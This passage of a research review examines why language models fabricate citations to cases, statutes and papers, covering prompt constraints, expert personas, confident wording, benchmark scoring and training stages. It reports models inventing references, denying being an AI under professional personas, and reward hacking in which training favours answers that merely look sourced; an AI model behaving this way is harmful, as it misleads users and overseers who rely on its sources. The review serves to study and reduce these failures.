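| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 |

The disorder made a clear difference. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on depression, which has an enormous literature, and 28% to 29% on the other two disorders. Narrowing the question made less difference. Overall, 24% of the references in specialized reviews were fabricated, compared with 17% in general ones, a gap that chance could explain. For body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied of the three, the specialized review had a lower fabrication rate than the general one.

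In that review GPT-4o gave only 17 references, although the prompt demanded 20. It may have fabricated less partly because it stopped early. With only one review per prompt, it is impossible to know whether a second attempt would have given similar results. The 176 references come from six texts, but the statistical tests treat each reference as a separate observation, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

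### When looser prompts move the error elsewhere

Removing the constraints doesn't necessarily make the text more accurate. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references. With unconstrained prompts, the more common problem was unsupported claims about the subject itself.

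The sample is small, at thirty-six documents from four systems, and the category "invalid or inconsistent" mixes invented references with sloppy details. The trade-off is still plausible, and it matters because a reader can discover a fabricated reference by looking it up, while an error in an unsupported sentence may go unnoticed for longer. A prompt that reduces the number of fabricated references may therefore leave a text just as wrong and make its errors harder to notice.

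### DOIs, page numbers and other details

A model can name a real paper and still get its details wrong. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named real papers about equally often, but Opus gave the right authors for those papers 78.7% of the time and Sonnet only 28.7%. No model got every field right in more than 54.6% of its responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%.

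Models are especially likely to get numbers wrong. In the reviews that Linardon and colleagues collected, 38% of the DOIs that GPT-4o gave for real works were wrong, as were 30% of the page ranges and 16% of the titles. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model asked for the DOIs of 50 publications left 38 blank and gave 12, all of them wrong.

Permission to leave a field blank doesn't always help. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), Niimi asked GPT-4.1 to suggest five recent papers in a given research area with journal, volume, issue and pages, and to leave any field empty if it was unsure. In the partly wrong records, the title, first author and year were typically exact, and the model filled the remaining fields with plausible values.

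One result seems to contradict this pattern. Chen and colleagues report that when they asked Qwen2.5-32B for 15 references, 53.5% of the DOIs were correct but only 40.2% of the titles were. A DOI can hardly be right for a paper whose title is wrong. Their software looked up the DOI first when there was one, so it may have counted a DOI as correct even when it led to a different real paper.

By the definition used here, a real title with another paper's DOI is a fabricated reference. Asking for DOIs can therefore raise the count of fabrications even if the model invents no more papers. None of these experiments compared the same prompt with and without a request for a DOI, so it is unknown whether the request also leads models to invent more papers.

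Asking for DOIs is still useful because they make invented references easy to catch. In the mental health reviews, GPT-4o attached a DOI to 33 of its fabricated references. Twelve of these DOIs led nowhere and 21 led to an unrelated article, so anyone who followed the links and read the pages would have caught all 33. Software that only checks whether a DOI leads somewhere would have passed the 21 that led to unrelated articles.

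Page numbers offer less protection, because the reader has to find the document before checking the page. Courts often expect lawyers to cite the exact page of a decision that supports a point, but none of these experiments tested that. The page errors Linardon and colleagues counted were in the range of pages an article occupies in its journal.

### Exact sections and exact cases

Models make different errors when citing statutes and cases because the two are identified differently. China's Civil Code has 1,260 articles, so any number from 1 to 1,260 points to a real article, even if it is irrelevant to the question. But if a model combines two surnames, a court and a year at random, the resulting case almost certainly doesn't exist.

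*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, has separate labels for the resulting errors. Citing "Article 1300" of the Civil Code is a fabrication. Citing Article 1062 as the rule on a couple's joint debts is a misattribution, because that article governs their joint property. Another label covers answers that give the right article but the wrong paragraph, an error that can arise only when an answer specifies the paragraph.

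In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026), GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus wrote 189 answers to essay questions from the exam, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent they mentioned. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 66.9% were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the 2,575 mentions of laws.

The gap is large enough to hold up despite the study's weaknesses, but the exact figures aren't fabrication rates. The only annotator also marked a real law as hallucinated if the answer misquoted it, so the 14.8% includes misattributions. Every prompt told the model to act as a Japanese legal expert, and the researchers didn't vary how strictly it had to cite.

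The prompts did vary in whether they contained the relevant articles of law, and all those compared here also included sample answers. Adding the articles clearly helped two of the three models. The hallucinated share of legal mentions fell from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3. For GPT-4o it fell only from 11.5% to 10.2%, which wasn't a real improvement. The share fell because GPT-4o made more correct mentions, while its hallucinated mentions went from 16 to 17.

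Current models almost never invent sections of a statute, at least in Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) asked 33 models to decide 500 Thai court cases from memory and name the sections that applied, then checked every section against the Thai statute book. Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692.

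Weaker models still invent many citations. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open model from Nvidia, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited. Across all 33 models, 82% of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, rather than a section number beyond the end of a real code. So the closed list helps only models that know which laws exist.

A model can cite only sections that exist and still miss the right one. Akarajaradwong and colleagues compared the sections each model cited from memory with those the court had relied on. On a scale from 0 (no sections in common) to 1 (identical lists), the commercial models from the large providers scored between 0.26 and 0.60. Some of the extra sections the models cited may still have been relevant, even though the court didn't rely on them.

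Even the right section number can lead to the wrong answer, because legislatures amend sections without renumbering them. In one of the Thai cases, decided in 2014, a woman claimed her dead sister's pension payment. She lost because the section then in force didn't list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. A model that cites the correct section but applies the amended text would wrongly decide in her favor. Of the 156,650 Thai decisions in the researchers' collection, 50.7% cite law that has since changed.

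Errors about real sections have also reached courts. Slaw, a Canadian legal website, describes a dispute in British Columbia in which a man without a lawyer relied on six sections of the Strata Property Act. None contains what he claimed, but all six exist, so a check for fabricated references would not have caught the errors.

### What the model knows decides

The same constraint can be harmless for one model and very harmful for another, depending on how many suitable works each model can recall. A demand for eight references improved Claude Sonnet's list but made Qwen's much worse. When asked for exact Thai sections, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none, while the Nemotron models invented thousands. Rao and Callison-Burch note that Niimi found accuracy rising with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

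Without search, a demand for recent papers is the first constraint to avoid, because it excludes the works that models cite most reliably. Requiring a minimum number of references is risky on narrow topics and with small models, but much less so when a strong model covers a broad field. Requesting a citation style is harmless, and a DOI is worth requesting if someone will follow the link. The best current models can supply real statute sections, though someone still has to read them. Demanding an exact case carries a much higher risk of invention, at least on the evidence from older models.

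The person writing the prompt usually can't tell how many suitable works the model can cite accurately from its training data. If a developer writes "cite five cases since 2020" into a system prompt, the rule applies to every question users ask, including those for which the model can't accurately cite even one such case.

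## Expert personas and demands for a confident tone

No published experiment appears to have tested whether telling a model to act as a senior lawyer makes it invent more cases. Studies of expert personas mostly measure exam accuracy, where the effects range from a loss of about five points to a small gain. Expert roles may also discourage abstention, since models given such roles overestimate how well they will do and often leave out an honest admission that they almost always make without a role. Confident wording by the user has mixed effects, and in some models it increases abstention.

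### A role, a tone and a confident client

Suppose the law firm adds "Answer with confidence and don't hedge" to its instruction, and the client writes, "I'm sure an Ohio court has ruled on repainting. Which case was it?" The model now has an expert role, an instruction to sound certain and a user who sounds certain, and each could have a different effect on whether the model abstains.

The role matters because of the text a model learned from. Senior lawyers' writing is full of case names and seldom admits that the writer can't think of one, so a model continuing in that voice may tend to name a case. The role could also have the opposite effect, because careful lawyers check a citation before using it, and a model might imitate that caution.

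An instruction to sound certain is about wording. A model can follow it and still abstain, because "I know of no case on this point" is a confident sentence. But the model may treat an admission of ignorance as a hedge and drop it along with "perhaps" and "probably".

The client's question assumes that the case exists, so to abstain, the assistant has to contradict the client as well as admit that it can't name a case.

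Real prompts often combine several of these elements with others. *Ten simple rules to leverage large language models for getting grants*, a guide for scientists, recommends a prompt that tells the model to respond "like an academic colleague", cite published sources, avoid inventing any, and acknowledge uncertainty. If that prompt led to fewer fabricated references, the result wouldn't show which part was responsible.

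### Exam scores with and without a role

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested twelve personas on six open models. Eight were experts in areas such as math, coding or writing, and four were behavioral roles such as critic or safety monitor. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest version of the expert personas and 66.3% with the longest.

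The same long expert personas raised scores in five of the eight categories on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores open-ended answers out of ten. These included writing and extracting information from a text (by 0.65). The personas lowered scores in coding (by 0.65), humanities and math. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice without a persona, but got it wrong with a math persona.

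Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona pushes the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. Consistent with this, the models tuned most heavily to follow system prompts lost the most accuracy on MMLU. A closed-book citation depends entirely on recall, so if this explanation is right, the senior-lawyer role could leave a model with fewer real cases that it can cite accurately, even if the role doesn't affect how often the model abstains.

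Other results are more favorable to personas. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and math, with 21,575 questions in all. Some personas named the subject of the task ("You are an expert in biology"), while others named the topic of the individual question, such as Minoan civilization. Personas helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of persona. The worst result was for Gemma-2-27B with very narrow expert personas, where the model did significantly worse on 22% of the tasks and better on half as many.

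Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies count results. Luz de Araujo and colleagues count "no significant difference" as a success, and 20 of their 27 tasks have fewer than 1,000 questions. A loss of three or four points, like the one on MMLU, could easily go undetected in a task of that size. But when they pooled all the tasks, narrower expert personas still produced a small gain and broad ones produced no clear change, so the disagreement isn't only statistical.

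The wording of the personas probably accounts for some of it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-line personas, whereas Hu and colleagues also used full descriptions and found that longer ones lowered MMLU scores more. A persona written for one question can also contain a hint. Telling a model that it is an expert in "properties of the ceiling function" tells it which mathematics to use, which may explain the gain.

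Personas also affect different models differently, so a result for one model is weak evidence about another. Hu and colleagues found that almost any persona, expert or not, raised the overall MT-Bench scores of models trained on the written-out reasoning of DeepSeek's R1.

Irrelevant details in a prompt can affect a model's scores more than expertise does. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also told the models "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", and some scores fell by almost 30 points. That figure is extreme because they reported the worst result from twelve names or six colors for each task. Still, names or colors significantly changed the results in 14% to 59% of the tasks, depending on the model. Each extra degree of specialization in an expert persona added an average of 0.8 points. If an experiment uses only one wording of "senior lawyer", researchers can therefore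 easily mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the role.

### Answers that sound more expert

Most people who write a persona prompt want open-ended advice rather than exam answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question without a role, as a generic expert, and with a detailed role that software had picked in one of two ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them.

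The roles made the answers sound more expert without making them more accurate. Expertise depth rose from 3.64 without a role to as much as 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to as low as 4.51. Accuracy was 4.05 without a role and between 3.99 and 4.05 with one. The detailed roles produced much longer answers. Roles helped most when people wanted advice in medicine or psychology, but in law the prompt without a role had the highest average score.

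Xiao and colleagues did not count or check references. An answer that named an invented case might have scored higher for depth, since a case name makes an answer look expert. The longer answers may also have contained more references.

### Why a role could discourage admissions

Accuracy on exam questions is only indirect evidence about invented references. A persona that lowers a model's MMLU score by five points makes it choose wrong answers more often, but multiple-choice exams don't normally include "I don't know" as an option. A model that recalls fewer cases could invent more of them or abstain more often, and exam scores don't show which it would do.

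*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Llama-3-70B's estimates of their own performance in various roles with their actual performance. The models overestimated their performance in expert roles and underestimated it in lay roles, while their actual accuracy stayed about the same. If a model abstains when its estimate of its own accuracy is low, an expert role would make it abstain less often without giving it any more sources to cite.

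The nearest thing to a test of whether personas discourage honest admissions looked at whether models admit to being an AI, rather than whether they admit to lacking a reference. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked sixteen open models questions such as "How did you acquire your knowledge?" and counted how often they acknowledged being an AI. They did so in at least 99.8% of answers when given no role or the role of an AI assistant. With a professional persona, the average fell to 36.2%, ranging from 60.1% for a financial advisor to 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. Some models described attending medical school and completing a surgical residency.

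The comparison with references is imperfect. Diep's neurosurgeon prompt gave the model 25 years of experience at top medical centers, so a model that described a human career was elaborating on what the prompt had told it, whereas "You are a senior lawyer" doesn't imply that a case on repainting exists. Still, the result shows that a role can stop models from making a true statement that they readily make without one.

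Diep then tried to restore the admission while keeping the neurosurgeon role. Adding "Always prioritize honesty" raised the rate only from 22.7% to 26.2%. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%, although the effect varied between models. If references work the same way, a general appeal to honesty in the firm's prompt would help less than a sentence about what to say when the model can't name a case.

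Giving a model a role does not necessarily make it less likely to decline. When Hu and colleagues gave models the persona of a safety monitor, refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. Refusing a harmful request is different from admitting ignorance, but the result makes it plausible that a model told "You are a law librarian who verifies every citation" would admit ignorance at a different rate from one told "You are a senior lawyer."

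### Confidence in the model's own words

None of these experiments told a model to sound certain. The closest evidence comes from *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026). The researchers took questions that four open models had answered wrongly from memory and repeated each one with the model's own wrong answer inserted into the conversation, as if the model had already said it. The answer was worded either as a hedged guess ("My best guess is...") or as a flat statement ("The answer is..."). In one version of the test, the model also received passages on the topic that did not contain the answer, so abstaining was usually the right response.

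The flat statement reduced abstention by 31.9 points in Google's Gemma 4 and 6.7 points in OpenAI's gpt-oss, compared with no earlier answer. Of the 383 questions Gemma abstained on without an earlier answer, it still abstained on 190 after the flat statement and adopted the wrong answer on 160.

Comparing the flat statement with the hedged guess isolates the effect of tone better, because both contain the same wrong answer. Across the four models, among replies that committed to an answer, 58.6% repeated the wrong one after the hedged guess and 81.8% did after the flat statement.

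This could matter when an assistant is told to sound certain. It might open with "Ohio law is clear on this", and then have to write the citation as a continuation of text that expresses no doubt. That may make it more likely to invent a case, but this is still a guess.

### Confidence in the user's words

Pagadala and colleagues also had the user assert the wrong answer: "I'm certain the answer is *c*. Please confirm it." With the same unhelpful passages, this wording raised abstention by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 in Alibaba's Qwen3.5. It barely changed abstention in Gemma, and Nvidia's Nemotron hardly ever abstained under any wording. The increases may come from the request to confirm rather than from the user's certainty, since the reply "I can't confirm that" counts as abstaining.

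The user's insistence caused errors when the passages contained the answer. Gpt-oss lost 67 correct answers when the user's claim was added. In 34 of those cases it falsely abstained, even though the answer was available, and in 19 it agreed with the user. Nemotron mostly agreed with the user, and its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 40.3%.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in English, French and Spanish, tested whether a user's confident tone affects how models respond to common falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and medical myths. The prompts presented the same claim with different degrees of confidence, from "Could it be true that..." to "I firmly believe that...". A model passed if it rejected the claim or expressed uncertainty. Confident wording significantly lowered the pass rate in 10 of 17 models, by up to 15%. Dora (2025) reports in *Good answers are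 not necessarily factual answers* that Anthropic's models and the largest Llama models resisted the effect.

The falsehood in the client's question about the Ohio case is harder for a model to correct than an outright claim, because it is only implied. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025), a later round of the benchmark, found that models trained to reason before answering were better than other models at correcting false claims that users stated openly, but no better when a question merely assumed something false. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

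Le Jeune and colleagues also found that system prompts asking for short answers made 11 of the 17 models significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Dora explains that a good rebuttal takes space. The finding may not apply to references, because abstaining takes only a few words ("I know of no such case"). Naboulsi found that post-trained models fabricated more when asked for a longer answer, so asking for short answers could even reduce fabrication.

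### Fake references in the question

A user can also add authority by citing a source. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) built FalseCite, a set of 82,000 false claims, and gave the claims to three older models with and without a fake citation. A typical prompt attributed a wrong date for the founding of the Backstreet Boys to experts at a pop culture website. The table shows the share of false answers.

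| Model | No citation | Citation on a matching topic | Random citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.0% | 61.0% | 63.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 45.8% | 53.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 62.5% | 70.8% | 77.9% |

The judge was GPT-4.1, which was only 75.2% accurate on a separate test of spotting false answers. It couldn't look anything up, and Mao and colleagues show that how plausible a citation looked could affect its verdict. Random pairings were often absurd, such as a medical journal cited on soil, so the judge may have marked some answers as false because the citation looked odd. The size of the jump for GPT-4o-mini is therefore doubtful.

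A larger follow-up, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026), found no such uniform effect. It tested seven models on true and false claims and gave the judge the correct answer. On false claims, fake citations increased errors in three models by up to 4.6 points, but reduced them in three others, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, by 6.5 to 13.9 points. DeepSeek V3.2 showed no clear change. On true claims, fake citations increased errors in all seven models, by 3 to 22 points. Some models are apparently more likely to reject a whole statement when its citation looks wrong, even if the statement is true.

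In both studies, the user supplied the fake reference. The results show that citations in a prompt affect what a model accepts as true. Neither study counted references that the models invented themselves, so the results don't show whether a model would invent a case like *Pruitt v. Lakemont Rentals*.

### The missing experiment

The citation experiments did not test the effect of a persona. None of Naboulsi's four prompts assigned a role, and neither Chen and colleagues nor Naser varied the role. Choi and colleagues used an expert role in every prompt, so they had no prompts without one for comparison.

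The missing experiment would switch three sentences on and off independently, which gives eight system prompts.

| Element | Sentence to add or leave out |
|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a senior lawyer." |
| Citation demand | "Name the case that supports your answer." |
| Permission to abstain | "If you can't name a real case, say so." |

Half of the questions would have a real case that answers them, and half would have none. Unlike Naboulsi's questions, they should all be ones a model can answer usefully without naming a case, like the question about repainting.

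The hard part is making sure that no case exists. Naboulsi's check for nonexistent works is a useful starting point because it errs on the side of rejecting works. In a trial, it rejected all 30 pairs of near-duplicate works and 3 of 6 pairs that were merely related. But it compares titles, whereas here a lawyer would have to establish that no court has decided the point. Limiting the questions to one court that publishes all its decisions online would make that feasible.

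For questions that no case decides, any case the model cites as deciding the point is fabricated or misattributed. For the other questions, a reply that no case exists is a false abstention if the model could have named the real one. Researchers could check this by seeing whether the same model named the case under any of the other seven prompts. They should count replies that omit the citation separately from replies that say that no case exists.

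A test of expert personas needs to word the persona in several ways. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead, such as "Your favorite color is green", would show how much any added sentence changes the results. A cautious law librarian persona would also be worth testing.

The persona might do nothing by itself but make the citation demand more harmful. To measure that, let *F* be the share of answers with a fabricated reference under each combination of persona and demand:

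*I* = (*F*<sub>both</sub> − *F*<sub>demand only</sub>) − (*F*<sub>persona only</sub> − *F*<sub>neither</sub>)

If the persona raises fabrication from 10% to 12% without a demand, and from 34% to 44% with one, then *I* is 8 percentage points. A value near zero would mean that the persona and the demand act separately. Comparing *I* with and without the one-sentence permission to abstain would show whether the permission cancels the combined effect.

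The experiment would be practical, since about 360 questions per model would be enough to detect a rise from 34% to 39% with 80% probability. That takes about 1,450 answers with the persona and as many without it, and four of the eight prompts include the persona. Detecting a five-point value of *I* would take roughly four times as many questions. These figures treat all answers as independent, and using the same questions under every prompt would probably reduce the number needed. Adding "Answer with confidence and don't hedge" as a fourth element would double the number of prompts to sixteen and directly test whether an instruction to sound certain reduces abstention.

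## Why a model supplies a reference it does not have

A model may invent a reference because it lacks the knowledge and fills in the citation format anyway, because it follows the instruction literally, or because its training rewarded answers that look sourced. Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. On questions about obscure works, Naboulsi estimates that fully post-trained models fabricate about twelve times as often as the base models they came from, which had learned from largely the same text. The other two explanations are still hard to separate, because no published experiment appears to have changed only the reward for citing and then checked whether the references exist.

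### What each explanation predicts

The missing-knowledge explanation is that a model without access to sources knows the format of a citation but never learned the details of the real one, so it fills in the format with invented details. If this is right, models should fabricate more often when the real reference is harder to recall. Fabrication should be rare for famous cases, common for obscure ones, and less frequent in larger models.

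Literal obedience would explain why the model starts writing a citation at all. The law firm's prompt makes no exception for questions that no case decides. A junior lawyer would infer one, but a model may not have learned to, because most of the example answers in its training show an assistant doing what the user asked. The writer of an example with a citation presumably had the source at hand, but the model may never have memorized it, so the model can learn to answer a request for a source with text that only looks like a citation. If this explanation is right, fabrication should rise when a prompt demands citations, stay low when nobody asks for any, and fall when the prompt permits the model to say it has none.

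The reward-hacking explanation is that models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. In later stages of training, people or programs score the model's answers, but they often don't look up the references because checking every one takes a lot of work. An invented reference can then score as well as a real one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if a reward favors length and confidence over accuracy, training will shift a model toward detailed fabrications. If this explanation is right, models should add references even when nobody asks, do so more over the training stages that use rewards, and fabricate at a different rate under a different reward.

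All three explanations could apply to the same answer. Missing knowledge would explain why *Pruitt v. Lakemont Rentals* isn't a real case, and either of the others would explain why the assistant named a case instead of abstaining.

### Why one-off facts go wrong

The best-developed theory comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. In one of their examples, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama fabricated references when asked, without web search, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. They gave three different titles and the years 2002, 2005 and 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, from 2001.

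Half of their argument concerns base models and supports the missing-knowledge explanation. Take all plausible statements of some kind, such as case citations, and divide them into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. Then build a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from real text and half are errors picked at random. Use the model as the judge, so that a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

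error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

The error rate is how often the model's own statements are wrong. The term |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model assigns a probability above 1/|*E*| to its own statements and how often it does so for real ones. Ordinary pretraining keeps *δ* small, because a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities.

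So a base model that can't tell real citations from invented ones will also write invented ones. If it does no better than chance at telling them apart, it misjudges half of them, and the formula implies that nearly every citation it writes is wrong.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the result is that a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The volume and page number of an obscure court decision are like a birthday, since nobody can work them out from the names of the parties. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so the errors in real text should raise the error rate further. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which makes an earlier version of the argument,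 opens by discussing references to articles that don't exist.

The bound doesn't force a finished assistant to invent anything. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, return "I don't know" for everything else, and never hallucinate. Training after the base stage could in principle move a model toward that behavior.

### When guessing pays

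Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, help explain why a model often supplies a reference instead of abstaining. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model has one case in mind and a 30% chance that it is the right one, citing it scores 0.3 points on average and abstaining scores 0. Citing would still score better at 1%.

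Under this scoring, a stricter demand for precision makes the model more likely to be wrong but never makes abstaining the better choice. If the question requires two cases and each has an independent 30% chance of being right, the model has a 9% chance of getting both, so its expected score is still more than the zero it would get for abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold *t* and that a wrong answer cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a reference has probability *p* of being right, the expected score for giving it is

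*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns this into *p* − *t*, so giving the reference pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. For the reference with a 30% chance, the scores are:

| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for citing | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | +0.13 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0 |
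| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper prints the cost at 0.75 as 2, which is a slip.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and the grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

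The argument assumes that the grader notices wrong answers. A grader who checks only whether a citation is present would give an invented case full marks. A model would then score better by citing something even with no chance of being right, and a penalty for errors would have no effect because the grader would never detect one. The rewarded-appearance explanation depends on assistants having been trained under this stronger incentive, which the arithmetic above doesn't establish.

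A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), adds an experiment in which four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) each answered 4,326 short factual questions. In one test, the models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. But with a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

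Stating the scoring rule in the prompt also helped. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the prompt set stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, worse than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question.

### Objections to the scoring argument

The arithmetic is sound, but it is unclear how much of a model's behavior it explains. Naboulsi objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes but never separate the two empirically. Their 2026 experiment doesn't separate them either, because it changes the description of the scoring in the prompt but not the model's training.

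Benchmarks also affect models only indirectly. A score influences which data, methods and versions a developer keeps, but it doesn't itself adjust a model's weights. Neither version of the paper measures how strong that influence is. The 2026 version also acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that handles stated penalties well might still guess when a client just asks for a case.

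*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists the scoring argument alongside two other explanations: a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input, and the effects of training on human ratings. The proof matters less for references than it seems to, because a model that can't name every real case can still decline to name one, as in the database example. Human ratings are a more serious alternative to the scoring argument, because a rater can favor a confident, well-referenced answer even when no benchmark is involved.

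Another difficulty is that the argument treats the model as a test-taker who checks its confidence before deciding whether to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that confidence and this decision are loosely connected. They gave ten open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before each model wrote its first word, they compared its strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an admission such as "I don't know".

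This difference predicted fairly well which questions had an answer. Its average AUROC was 0.81, meaning it ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet for 27% of the unanswerable questions, the tendency to answer was still stronger than the tendency to abstain. Parts of the network that favored answering acted in earlier layers, and parts that favored abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result.

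Nguyen and colleagues therefore call hallucination a failure of control rather than of knowledge, though none of their questions asked for references. The later parts might be too weak because the model has been rewarded for guessing, so their finding adds detail to the scoring argument more than it refutes it.

### Fabrication across the stages of training

Besides comparing prompts, Naboulsi ran three other experiments. One followed three base models through post-training, in which developers train a model on example answers, then on pairs of answers labeled better and worse, and then in a final stage. For the two Llama families, the final stage was reinforcement learning.

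The table pools all four prompts. The middle columns show how many answers contained any reference, real or not.

| Stage | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo-2 13B | Odds of a fabricated answer, relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.3% | 18.7% | 5.3% | 1 |
| After example answers | 61.5% | 66.6% | 54.9% | 10.0 |
| After preferences | 79.8% | 84.1% | 76.1% | 17.1 |
| Final model | 80.3% | 84.2% | 76.3% | 17.0 |

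For questions about obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final models. These two figures cover only obscure real works, although the abstract presents them as a rise "across the board". When the three extra models are included, the share rose from 8.1% to 44.8%.

Most of the increase, about four fifths on a logarithmic scale, appeared after the model was trained on example answers and before any training on preferences or rewards. This is hard to explain with a strict version of the rewarded-appearance explanation, since at that stage the model only imitates examples and nobody scores what it writes. It fits literal obedience well, because a base model learns to answer requests by imitating examples.

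A model can learn to prefer answers that look well sourced through imitation, without receiving a reward, if developers chose examples that looked well supported or had another chat assistant write them. Examples can also accidentally teach a model to guess. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning a model on information that was new to it first lowered its rate of hallucination and later raised it.

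Preference training may have raised the odds further, from 10 to 17 times those of the base models, and more answers contained references after it. But the margins of error are wide and overlap (5.5 to 18.4 before, 9.3 to 31.4 after). The last stage of training had no additional effect.

### The prediction about obscure works

Naboulsi tested for reward hacking mainly by predicting where fabrication would rise most steeply. A model can recall an obscure paper hardly any better than one that doesn't exist, so if missing knowledge were the only cause, it should behave much the same on both. Naboulsi expected the steepest rise on obscure works if training had instead taught models to fabricate where it earns the most reward.

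Training did not clearly increase fabrication more for obscure works than for well-known ones. Each stage of training multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4, and the multiplier for obscure works was only 1.09 times the multiplier for well-known ones (95% interval 0.98 to 1.21). With fifteen models, that ratio was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01). Fabrication rose more slowly on questions with no source than on the others, perhaps because it started high and had less room to rise.

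The result with twelve models is weak evidence against a steeper rise on obscure works, because twelve models gave only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. The planned 23 would have given a 97.5% chance. Fifteen models gave 83%, or 69% at the strictest threshold the test might have to meet, and their estimate was in the opposite direction. A steeper rise is therefore unlikely, at least in open models of this size.

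This counts against the version of the reward-hacking explanation in which models learned a strategy specifically for hard questions. It provides little evidence about a version in which models were simply rewarded for citing, because a grader who counts references would reward them equally on easy and hard questions, and fabrication would rise on both. Naboulsi suggests a similar explanation but rightly labels it an interpretation, because it would have fit either outcome and so isn't supported by the one that occurred.

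### A signal inside the model

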